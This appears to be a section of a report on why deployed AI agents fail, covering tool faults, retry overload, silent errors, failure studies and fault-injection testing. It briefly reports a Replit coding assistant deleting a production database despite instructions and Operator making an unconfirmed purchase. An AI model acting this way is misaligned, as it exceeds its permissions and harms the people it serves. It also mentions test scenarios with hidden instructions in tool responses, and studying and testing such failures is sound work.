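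Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured a similar effect after failed tool calls in very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). When the transcript contained the failed call and its error message, the probability of choosing that call again from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call itself, and it made little difference whether the message reported a failure or a success.

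Deleting a failed call from the history can lead an agent to repeat it. If a payment timeout were deleted from the refund agent's history, for example, the agent could issue a second payment. In Gumaan's experiments, as Woo and colleagues point out, models repeated the failed call most often when the harness removed the attempt entirely, presumably because they had no record of it. Replacing the raw record with a description of the failure removed 76% of the harmful effect. Keeping only the most recent turns did improve accuracy for some of the models without thinking in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, but that task needs only the latest total.

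### Retries that overload other systems

A tool error can also affect people outside the original run, because retries can multiply the load on a shared database. Suppose the harness tries an order lookup up to three times. Each try goes to a gateway that calls the order service up to three times, and for each call the order service queries the database up to three times. If the database is down, one lookup can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries. If the model then calls the lookup twice more, the total can reach 81.

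The multiplication is easy to miss because it barely occurs when the database is healthy. If each query failed independently 10% of the time, all three attempts would fail in only one of every 1,000 lookups, so the upper layers would rarely retry and the average lookup would take about 1.1 queries. The average rises towards 27 only during an outage, when the database is least able to handle extra traffic.

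Retries can keep a system down after the original fault is gone. Suppose the order service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Its database stops for a minute, and requests pile up in a queue. When the database returns, the service starts with the oldest requests, but the callers have already timed out and sent them again. The service is therefore working at full capacity on requests that have already timed out. If every caller makes three attempts, the service receives 2,100 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing.

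Engineers call this a *metastable failure*. The system was stable at 700 requests a second, but now retries keep it overloaded even though the database is working again. This can happen when the service's capacity is above its normal load but below its load with retries. At a normal load of 300 requests a second, three attempts each would produce only 900, and the queue would eventually clear. With 27 attempts per request, a normal load of 38 a second would keep the service overloaded.

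To end the failure, operators have to reduce the load until the queue clears, for example by turning off retries or rejecting new requests. Random delays stop callers from retrying at the same moment, but they don't reduce the number of retries. Allowing only one layer to retry would reduce the 27 queries to three. A developer who tests one run at a time could count the queries from a single lookup but wouldn't see the overload.

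### The platform crisis that never happened

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) traces a complete error cascade through a personal assistant in daily use, which Wu built and operates. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026 and communicates with its user through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect information, maintain a store of notes and send summaries. Its main model is Qwen3-235B, with seven other model providers available. By June the system had 4,286 unit tests.

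Wu examined 22 incidents from April to early June in which something failed while every automatic check reported that all was well. These silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Correct code met an unexpected feature of the live machine | 1 |
| The code assumed a file location or input format that production did not match | 4 |
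| Software discarded an error or removed the information about its cause | 5 |
| Faulty context led to confident false content | 4 |
| Someone missed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the problem | 8 |

The false report belongs to the fourth group. It began in a nightly job that summarises about 290 notes in two stages. First, a language model extracts interesting points from the notes, and the job saves them in a cache. Then a model looks for connections between those points and writes a digest for the user.

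One night, text from a website contained a malformed character. The program writing the request to the model crashed halfway through, leaving the request incomplete. The software connecting the assistant to its model providers rejected it with an HTTP 400 error, which means the request was invalid.

Up to this point, the failure was visible. But the job's logging function wrote its messages to standard output, which the job also used for results. The job saved all of this output in the cache, which filled with lines about an HTTP 400 error and bad JSON in the request. The second model had instructions to find connections between interesting points, and its input now included these error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", though there had been no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user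 as a normal digest.

Wu divides the causes of each incident into three parts. The *trigger* is the event that starts it, here the malformed character. The *amplifier* is the design flaw that lets the error spread, here the use of one channel for both error messages and results. The *concealer* is whatever keeps people from noticing, here probably the lack of any check on whether the cache contained notes or errors, together with a digest that looked normal.

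This division helps decide what to repair. Removing malformed characters would stop this trigger, but another bad request could produce another error message and another invented story. Wu added that protection and instructed the model not to invent facts, but the most important repair was a few characters of code that sent log messages to a separate channel. An HTTP 400 error could still leave the digest short of material, but the error text would no longer reach the model as if it were news.

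Wu's incidents can't show how common such cascades are. They come from one system on one computer, and Wu included only failures that went unnoticed for a time and were later investigated. A system that sends its user written digests also has more opportunities to turn errors into false stories than one that only issues refunds.

Nobody independently checked the classification either. Wu sorted the incidents with Claude, which had also helped to build the system, investigate the failures and draft the paper. Another investigator might have chosen a different amplifier or put an incident in a different group. However, the code and investigation reports are public, and one well-documented case is enough to show that this kind of cascade happens. The least certain part of the explanation is why the model produced the story it did. Wu argues that trouble at a platform was the most likely theme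 for text full of error codes. This is plausible, but repeated runs with the same cache would be a better test.

### How a tool error becomes an unfamiliar input

The model that wrote the false digest received an input very different from its usual one. The refund agent can also face an unfamiliar input, even when the customer's request is ordinary. If its tests contain only correct search results, a faulty search gives it a prompt that the tests didn't include, and each later action based on the wrong order can make the prompt even less like the tested ones.

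The unfamiliar input may also arrive after the original problem seems over. In another of Wu's incidents, a monitoring program sent the user an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant replied that it had received a follow-up task about the alert and told the user to give a scheduling program full access to the computer's disk.

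The same failure can therefore be explained as a tool failure or as an unfamiliar input. In the blender refund, an engineer who starts with the search will find a broken tool, while one who starts with the next model call will find an agent that mishandled a kind of prompt it had never been tested on. Both are right, and either a working search or an agent that detected the mismatch between the blender and the kettle would have prevented the refund.

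## Whether these are the two main causes

Both of the usual explanations fit the blender refund, but that doesn't establish that they fit most production failures. The claim that they do is part of a common argument for more testing:

1. Agents often fail in production after passing their developers' tests.
2. Most of these failures come from unfamiliar inputs or tool failures.
3. Wider tests would therefore prevent most of them.

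### Who makes the claim

Few writers state all three steps, though Bhattacharya comes close in *The Five Agent Failure Modes Nobody Catches in Staging*. Every production failure that Bhattacharya has debugged involved an agent that had passed staging, a trial in a copy of the live system. Bhattacharya blames real traffic, slow responses, unreliable tools and inputs that nobody thought to list. But if a company releases only agents that pass staging, every production failure will involve an agent that passed, whatever the cause.

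Much of the other support comes from companies with something to sell. Maxim AI's *Top 6 Reasons Why AI Agents Fail in Production* lists distribution shift and poor tool selection alongside hallucination, hostile instructions, slow responses and limited memory. It gives no figures for how often each one causes a production failure, and it ends by recommending the company's own platform for testing and monitoring agents. Its entry on tools is mostly about agents choosing or using tools badly, rather than tools failing. Accelirate's *Why AI Agents Fail in Production* mentions unexpected inputs and includes tool call failures in a list of eight common problems.

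Red Hat, which sells infrastructure software, offers a different diagnosis. It describes an agent that worked perfectly in development but failed three times in one night, and it blames missing infrastructure each time. Either company may be right, but Maxim AI and Red Hat each blame problems that their own products address, so their articles are poor evidence of what usually goes wrong.

### How often tested agents fail

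The claim that agents fail in production after passing tests is plausible, because even an agent with a low failure rate will fail every day if it handles enough tasks. It is harder to find out how often deployed agents fail, or how many of them had passed a serious test.

In 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents, all in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions on live users. Some of these agents may therefore have had no test suite to pass. If such an agent fails on an unusual request, its developers can't attribute the failure to a difference between the tests and production.

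In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development challenge. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. These figures rank development challenges rather than failures after release, and an agent that is hard to make reliable may not fail often once released. Many teams also limit the damage from mistakes. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

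The interviews come closer to identifying causes. Seven teams had incomplete test coverage and relied on expert review while they built their own test sets. Five had more errors as tasks grew more complex, and five had trouble connecting agents to older company systems. Incomplete coverage could include both unfamiliar inputs and tool failures, but Pan and colleagues did not trace individual failures to either. They also recruited partly through their professional networks and studied only agents that had reached deployment, so the results provide little evidence about agents that companies withdrew.

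### What the published counts measure

Two studies of bug reports do count causes. For *When Agents Fail* (2026), Islam, Ayon and colleagues collected 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agents, about three-quarters of them from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Two PhD students independently labelled the Stack Overflow and GitHub bugs, identifying the cause from the fix or an accepted answer, and a moderator settled their disagreements.

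Logic bugs, such as a missing condition in the code, were the most common type. They accounted for 22.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 30.2% of those on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Problems with software libraries and configuration came next. The type closest to a tool failure, an unavailable model or service, accounted for 1.8% on Stack Overflow and 0.9% on GitHub, and no type corresponded to an unfamiliar input.

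These low figures are weak evidence against the second premise. People mostly ask for help on Stack Overflow while they are still building something. Many of the bugs, such as a library that won't load, would stop an agent from running, so they can't explain why an agent fails after passing its tests.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The main annotator assigned each failure one type, with a language model as a second reviewer. Another person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and agreed fairly well on the type (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

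| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input had the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| The system failed to generalise to new conditions | 4.3% | 0.1% |

On a strict reading of the second premise, only the first and last rows count, and they cover about 26% of the GitHub failures. Including misused tools and badly formatted inputs raises the share to 47%. In the research papers, the corresponding shares are 7% and 10%.

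Neither column is a fair sample of production failures. The GitHub search terms included "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash", which favour failures involving tools. Researchers tend to write about planning and reasoning. Li and colleagues warn against treating the shares as estimates of how common each failure is.

The single generalisation failure on GitHub is even less informative. Whether an input was unfamiliar depends on what the developer had tested, and a bug report rarely includes the test suite. If the refund agent mishandled a request involving a gift, an annotator might classify the bug report as a planning error or a misunderstood request. The annotator would have to know that the tests included no gifts to call it distribution shift.

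The three studies therefore answer different questions:

| Study | What it counted | Who assigned the causes | Had the agents passed tests? | Were they in production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Development practices and challenges | Developers described their own problems | Often there was no benchmark set | Yes, or in pilot use |
| Islam and colleagues | Bugs in posts and code | Two annotators and a moderator | Unknown | Mostly still being built |
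| Li and colleagues | Failures in papers and on GitHub | An annotator and a language model, with a human check on a sample | Unknown | Unknown for most |

Adaline Labs' *Building AI Agents That Don't Break in Production* cites production data from the monitoring company Datadog that attributed 60% of agent errors to exceeded rate limits, a widely repeated figure. If "errors" here means error messages, one run that retries five times can add five to the count and still succeed. The limit may also come from the language model's provider rather than from any of the agent's tools. A confident wrong answer produces no error message, so it wouldn't appear in such a count.

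None of these sources ranks the causes of failure in a representative sample of deployed agents that had passed their tests. To do that, researchers would need to sample runs at random, including those that triggered no alert, and check whether each one ended correctly. For every failure, they would also need the original test suite and would have to rerun the agent, changing one condition at a time.

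### Failures that announce themselves

Bug reports over-represent visible failures, as Pandey and Singh argued about gateways, and the study of agent bugs clearly shows this pattern. Crashes made up 60.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 47.0% of those on GitHub, while silent failures, in which the agent didn't do its task and left no record of failing, made up 1.6% and 5.6%. A crash also stops the program, so the developer has to deal with it before continuing.

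A large difference in reporting rates can make the more common kind of failure look like the rarer one. Suppose engineers report half of all visible failures but only one silent failure in 50. If the bug tracker contains 90 visible failures and 10 silent ones, there were actually 180 visible failures and 500 silent ones. Silent failures make up 10% of the reports but 74% of all failures.

Some failures also take a long time to appear. Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose mistakes show up only as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. By then, it may be hard to trace the loss or delay to a particular run, let alone to one tool result.

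This bias makes timeouts and rate limits look too common, but it hides stale or truncated data, which are also tool failures. Unfamiliar requests are probably undercounted too, because they often lead to a fluent wrong answer. The same is probably true of requirements that nobody wrote down, since the agent can break one without producing an error. We can't tell from the reports alone whether the combined share of the two usual explanations is too high or too low.

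### Comparing new wording with tool faults

Experiments avoid the reporting problem because the researchers cause the failures themselves. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. At Princeton, they tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times under normal conditions and then made three separate changes.

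First, they reworded the instructions in five ways, using GPT-4o to imitate hurried users who make typos, abbreviate words and write in fragments. Second, they changed the tools' interfaces and data formats, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Third, they made tools fail, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate limits. They divided the agent's success rate under each change by its normal success rate and capped the result at 1.

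Rewording the tasks hurt performance more than tool faults or changed interfaces, which made little difference to most models. With those faults and changes, most models' scores were close to 1 on the airline tasks and high on GAIA. The effect of rewording varied widely between models. Most leading models still did well on the airline tasks, but the effect was larger on GAIA, where several models did much worse. The researchers suggest that an airline request allows only a few sensible actions, however the customer words it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

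This result supports half of the second premise, since a reworded request is a mild kind of unfamiliar input. However, the three changes were not equally severe. Every reworded task had new wording, but few tool calls returned a fault to the agent. According to the published code, the software caused a fault in 20% of calls and then retried the call itself up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which the agent received the fault was therefore

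0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021.

In a run of ten calls, the agent had about a 19% chance of receiving at least one fault, but without the automatic retries it would have been 89%. Only 7% of the faults were partial or empty results, the two kinds most likely to be silent, so these reached the agent in roughly one call in 700. The experiment shows that agents cope well with occasional visible faults when the harness retries automatically. It provides almost no evidence about silent faults, which did far more harm than visible ones on ToolMaze.

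The interface changes were mild as well. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed a parameter, they also gave the agent the new name in the tool's description. When a live service renames a parameter, the agent may still have the old description.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined rewording and tool faults in a smaller experiment with 20 tasks and two older models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording, which also added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

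The paper contradicts itself on whether tool faults did more harm. It lists a steeper decline under faults as one of its findings, and one chart shows faults lowering the success rate by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the agent's design. But in a separate test with a mixture of faults, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs, almost the same as the 96.9% above. Gupta also concludes that rate limits are the most harmful fault, because agents passed 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts. With 80 runs behind each figure, that is a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance.

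Gupta advises developers to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to succeed 70% to 80% of the time in production. This is a guess, because no agent in the experiment was in production.

Even a perfectly balanced experiment couldn't determine which cause produces more failures, because it doesn't measure how often each condition occurs. The number of extra failures from a condition is roughly

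runs affected × increase in the failure rate when the condition is present.

Suppose 60% of the shop's customers write in ways the tests didn't cover, and the agent's success rate is 5 percentage points lower on their runs. That adds 3 failures per 100 runs. Silent tool faults that affect 2% of runs and lower success on those runs by 70 points add 1.4. If they affect 5% of runs, they add 3.5, and tool faults become the larger cause. The larger cause can therefore differ between companies that use the same agent.

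### Causes outside the two explanations

Some production failures would occur even if customers wrote exactly what the tests contained and every tool worked. Some come from the requirement gap, where an agent follows the written policy but still does something the shop doesn't want. Others come from graders that accept wrong behaviour during testing. Graders can also reject correct behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, and the agents' success rates rose considerably on the remaining tasks.

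Chance is a third source of failure. In the Princeton experiment too, agents often failed a task they had completed on another run. Model updates can also break a working agent. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep older models running beside newer ones because an upgrade can disrupt instructions and tests written for the old model.

Deployment errors are easier to overlook because the agent itself may work correctly. Companies usually release an agent in a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. Platforms such as Docker routinely stop, restart and replace containers, and replacing one deletes anything stored only inside it. This is a problem if the agent needs to remember a conversation or wait several days for a person's approval.

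*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 public agent systems built with LangGraph, a widely used framework. It used the documentation of LangGraph and the container platforms to derive 14 guarantees that a deployment may have to provide, such as preserving saved conversations through a restart. At least one guarantee applied to 75.5% of the systems. Of the 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it in a restart and 41.5% would lose it when the platform replaced the container.

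Suppose the refund agent asks a manager to approve a $150 refund, and the shop updates its software before the manager answers. If the paused run was stored only in the old container's memory, it is lost and the customer hears nothing, even though the request was ordinary and the payment service worked. Of the 56 systems that pause for human input and that the researchers could assess, 23 would lose a paused run in a restart.

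To check their reading of the code, the researchers ran 12 of the systems and caused restarts, shutdowns and similar events. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. In the other two cases, the deployed software had safeguards that weren't visible in the public code. The researchers had also predicted that some guarantees would hold, and all seven they could score did.

These figures are shares of systems with a weakness, so we can't compare them directly with shares of failures. A system that loses its conversations when it restarts causes harm only if somebody still needs one of them. The sample also contains only public projects that use one framework, and the study did not establish which had passed tests. But Mastouri and colleagues also found 122 repairs for failures of this kind in public code, so developers do encounter them.

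Deployment errors also overlap with tool failures. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a request to stop, but Docker by default ends the process after 10. All eight deployments the researchers could assess kept the 10-second limit. When the researchers interrupted two such systems, the runs later resumed but repeated the step in progress. If that step were a refund, the customer could receive the money twice, as can also happen when the payment service's reply is lost.

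### Two incidents that fit several categories

In 2025, an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the gap between benchmark results and real use.

The deletion worked, so it is hard to call this a tool failure. The cause could be an unfamiliar input if something in the run differed from anything Replit had tested. The researchers suggest that tests with reworded instructions would have shown whether the assistant obeyed a ban on deleting the database. That is plausible, but they did not test the assistant this way. The deletion could also have been a rare failure under familiar conditions, which a few clean tests would probably have missed.

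Excessive permissions are the one contributing cause that follows from the basic facts. If the assistant had not had permission to delete the database, the same decision would have produced an error message and no data loss. In another case the researchers cite, OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A confirmation step that the agent couldn't bypass would have stopped the purchase.

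The second incident involved LangSmith, a service for testing and monitoring agents. According to The AI Engineer's *Why AI Agents Keep Failing in Production*, LangSmith's security certificate expired on 1 May 2025. Other programs use this certificate to verify that they have reached the right service. Its automatic renewal had been failing silently since January because of a conflicting record left over from an old configuration.

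This was a visible tool failure for programs that depended on LangSmith and a deployment error for the engineers who ran the service. The certificate renewal process had already been failing silently before May, but a connection test in April would have passed because the old certificate was still valid.

The categories overlap because they explain different things about a failure. "Tool failure" and "unfamiliar input" describe what triggered the problem, while "missing requirement" and "faulty grader" help explain why the tests didn't reveal it. "Excessive permissions" explains why a bad decision could do so much damage. One incident can have a cause of each kind, so a study that assigns one type to each failure, as Li and colleagues do, leaves the other contributing causes out of its percentages.

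### From causes to wider tests

Even if the second premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. A wider test suite prevents a failure only if it reproduces the condition that causes it, the grader recognises the bad result, and the developers then fix the agent. Suppose unfamiliar inputs and tool failures cause 70% of production failures, the new tests reveal 60% of these, and the developers fix 80% of what the tests reveal. The tests would then prevent

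0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336,

or about a third of all failures. If the two causes accounted for every failure, the share would still be only 48%.

Wider tests can also prevent failures that the second premise leaves out. The refund agent's developer could restart the agent's container while a refund is waiting for approval and check whether the request survives. A developer relying on the usual explanations would have little reason to write this test, because it involves no new kind of customer and no faulty tool.

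Other failures call for a limit on what the agent can do. If the payment service itself rejects any refund above $100 without a manager's approval, the agent can't send a customer $400 on its own, even if a hostile message, a wrong order record or chance variation between runs leads it to try.

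## Testing more conditions before release

Before adding tests, a developer needs to know which conditions the existing ones include. Test coverage is the share of relevant inputs, conditions and faults that the tests include, and it depends on what the developer decides to count. If the shop's 300 tests include every kind of refund request but no broken tools, coverage is complete when the developer counts only requests, but incomplete when tool failures are counted too.

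Developers have no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent's tests are sufficient, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). They use their own judgment, for example by grouping past queries and testing some from each group.

### Why the share of code executed says little

Programmers usually measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. A single successful refund might run most of the refund agent's harness. But the same lines run whether the language model approves a valid claim or an invalid one, so programmers can learn almost nothing about the model's decisions from code coverage.

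Code coverage, the share of code that tests run, is a weak measure of how well the tests check the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the test suites of ten popular open-source agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a requested tool call. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. The researchers then used mutation testing, which means they inserted small artificial faults into the code and ran the tests again. The tests detected 34% of the faults, and no suite detected as many as 38%. The tests ran another 26% of the faults without failing, so they missed more than four in ten of the faults they ran.

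Error handling had especially poor coverage. In a sample of 700 decision points, the tests tried every outcome for 38% of those that handle tool requests but only 18% of those that handle error recovery. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool requests are easier to test because they have a fixed format, while recovery depends on what has already happened in the run.

Better tests of the harness are still worth having. The same researchers built a test generator that found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 69 of which developers had confirmed when the paper appeared. Its tests caught 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best existing generator caught 2. But high coverage may partly reflect a large number of tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's ability to find faults once its size is taken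 into account.

### What to count instead

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five measures of test coverage: the tools an agent uses, the decision paths it takes, the states it reaches, the boundary cases it meets and the models it runs on. Tool coverage is the easiest to calculate but is weak by itself, because one successful call to each of the refund agent's three tools would bring it to 100%.

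To cover unfamiliar inputs and tool failures, a developer can count six dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples for the refund agent | A failure that a gap can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | Single item, partial refund, gift, disputed delivery | The agent refunds the person who received a gift instead of the buyer |
| Starting state | One account, two accounts, an earlier refund | The agent picks the wrong account |
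| Tool | Order lookup, policy search, payment service | The agent handles a failed lookup well but a failed payment badly |
| Fault | Timeout, expired credentials, stale data | The agent treats last week's record as current |
| Timing | First call, just before payment, just after payment | The agent pays, loses the reply and pays again |
| Persistence | One call, several calls, the whole run | The agent retries until it runs out of calls |

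The developer chooses the values in each row. If "gift" is missing from the list of requests, a suite can reach 100% coverage without testing any gift requests.

### From 864 combinations to 72 tests

Suppose the shop's agent grows to eight tools, and the developer wants to test nine kinds of fault, the same numbers as in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments on fabrication. Each fault can follow one of three persistence patterns and start at one of four points in the run. Testing everything would take

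8 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 864 combinations.

Testing each one 20 times, to allow for variation between runs, would take 17,280 runs. Bhardwaj spent $227 on 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. At that price, the full set would cost roughly $500. But Bhardwaj also estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would bring the total to between $86,000 and $259,000.

A plan that includes every pair of values at least once needs fewer tests. Every tool is tested with every fault, every fault with every timing, and so on, but not every combination of all four is tested. There are 8 × 9 = 72 pairs of a tool and a fault, and each test can include only one of them, so the plan needs at least 72 tests.

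In this case 72 tests are also enough. The tools are numbered from 0 to 7 and the faults from 0 to 8, and each pair gets one test. The remainder after dividing the sum of the pair's numbers by 3 selects the persistence pattern, and the remainder after dividing it by 4 selects the timing. Each tool and each fault is then tested with all three patterns and all four timings. Because the sums run from 0 to 15, all 12 combinations of pattern and timing also appear. At 20 runs each, the 72 tests take 1,440 runs, a twelfth of the original number.

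A table of tests like this is a *covering array*. Each row is a test, and each column is a factor such as the tool or the fault. In an array of strength t, any t columns contain every combination of their values at least once. The 72 tests have strength 2. Reaching strength 3 would take 8 × 9 × 4 = 288 tests.

Finding the smallest array is hard in general, so practical tools produce arrays that are close to the smallest, as IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains. The tools can also exclude impossible combinations, such as a policy search that pays a customer twice. Developers can also check the tests they already have using what NIST, the US standards agency, calls combinatorial coverage, the share of combinations that a set of tests includes. If every tool works in all 300 tests, the tests cover 0 of the 72 tool and fault pairs.

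The savings grow with the number of factors. Adding request type as a factor with six values raises the full count from 864 to 5,184, but the minimum for covering every pair is still 72 rows, because tools and faults have 72 combinations and no other pair of factors has more. The actual array may need a few more rows.

### Why pairs might be enough

The evidence for covering arrays comes from failures in ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they examined in several fields. If no fault needs more than n conditions to trigger it, testing every combination of n values is as effective as exhaustive testing. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), software failures typically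 involve one or two parameters and generally fewer than six.

Testing all pairs of values can still miss many faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which it could identify between 50% and 97% of them. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six values when developers need very strong assurance. The shop's example has only four factors, so covering every combination of four means running all 864 tests.

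Testing every pair of values can miss the refund that is paid twice. A minimal array combines the payment service with a lost reply in exactly one test. The failure also depends on the kind of request, because the service may reject a repeated full refund. If six kinds of request are used equally often, that test has about a one in six chance of including a partial refund. A developer who already suspects this failure should add a test for it by hand.

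Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limit their argument to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. An agent's behaviour often depends on them, because every earlier result stays in its prompt. SBA Research (2019) lists other weaknesses, including timing and the way testers group values. If the developer treats all stale data as one value, a test with an hour-old record also counts as a test of a year-old one. These studies predate language-model agents, so the 50% to 97% range may not apply to such agents.

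The 72 tests give every fault equal weight, however rare it is in production, so their pass rate doesn't predict the agent's success rate there either.

### Replaying a run with one fault

A covering array tells the developer which faults to test but not how to cause them. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe an open-source tool for this, which they built for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

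1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and AgentCheck records every response.
2. The developer chooses one call and one fault. The agent starts again, and AgentCheck alters the response to that call.
3. When the agent repeats a call from the recording, AgentCheck returns the recorded response. After the agent departs from its original path, its new calls go to the real tools.
4. Fixed rules decide whether the agent handled the fault acceptably, and the display marks where the two runs diverged.
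5. The developer adds a possible fix and repeats the run with the identical fault. AgentCheck confirms the fix if every failed check now passes.

The refund agent's developer could record the cracked-kettle run, then replay it with last week's copy of the order record. The policy search would return the same text as before, so a changed result would be easier to trace to the stale record. Mazumder and Lia advise developers to use read-only or isolated tools, because recording makes real calls and replaying may too. The refund agent should therefore use a test payment account.

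The tool comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four faults affect execution: timeouts, server errors, denied permission and renamed fields. Four affect data, which may be stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The other four are security attacks, in which a tool's response or description contains hidden instructions, a false claim or an order to send private data elsewhere. Mazumder and Lia tested four models, one of them in two harnesses:

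| Model | Execution (of 40) | Data (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both harnesses) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every model did worst on faulty data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five configurations reported that figure as current, although the tool's response included the year. These models are well behind the current leaders, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing faults than for predicting how a new agent would do.

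They then tried several fixes on Llama. Automatic retries raised its passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but didn't help with stale data, where passes went from 4 to 3. Retries also raised passes on denied permission from 3 to 10, although repeating a request doesn't normally grant permission. This is probably because AgentCheck alters only one call, so the retry gets the normal response. If the refusal had lasted for the whole run, retrying would have achieved nothing. A developer who tested only the one-call version could release a "confirmed" fix that fails against a real refusal, which is a good reason to count persistence as a dimension.

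Small differences between scores may be noise. Without any fix, Llama passed five of the ten permission scenarios in the main comparison and three in the baseline for this experiment. AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, so it can't test what happens when the order lookup fails and the payment service then times out.

### Chaos engineering and faults that never fire

Engineers used *chaos engineering* to test systems long before they had agents to test. They define normal operation, deliberately cause a failure such as the loss of a server, and check whether the system keeps working. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random. ReliabilityBench, described earlier, applies chaos engineering to agents. Huo and colleagues note that agent frameworks rarely include a way to inject faults. They also cite evidence that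 only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those tests deal with security.

A fault test doesn't show how an agent handles a fault if the fault never reaches it. Suppose a developer schedules a timeout for the third tool call in each of 100 runs, but in 40 of them the agent succeeds after only two calls. If it mishandles the timeout in 30 of the other 60 runs, the pass rate is 70%, although the agent handled only half of the timeouts it met. The test software should record whether each fault fired and changed the response, because some of Kaynar and colleagues' partial-result faults did not.

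AgentCheck's faults took effect in all 120 scenarios. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a fault as triggered only when it has taken effect and the agent has received the faulty response. By that definition, faults were triggered in 1,189 of its 1,191 runs.

They also argue that the test should record what else the agent saw. In one of their tests, an airline's system reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. An agent can discover the error by reading the reservation again. Across five models, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. The agent had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57.

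Most of these agents never looked for contrary evidence, which the total alone does not show, so the right fix is to make the agent check. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. The interface also affected the results. In 115 paired runs, removing a cue to read the reservation again raised the number of misled runs from 76 to all 115.

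DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score on AgentCheck's 12 faults, which don't include a tool reporting a change it never made. The two experiments used different harnesses and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a high score on one list of faults may be a poor predictor of how an agent handles a fault that isn't on the list.

### Regenerating replies to real conversations

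Customers' messages are harder to list than faults, but a developer can reuse real ones instead of inventing more. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method for forecasting misbehaviour described earlier, has a new model write the next reply in old conversations. The conversations are a random sample, so common requests appear more often than rare ones, as they would in production. An automated search also looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

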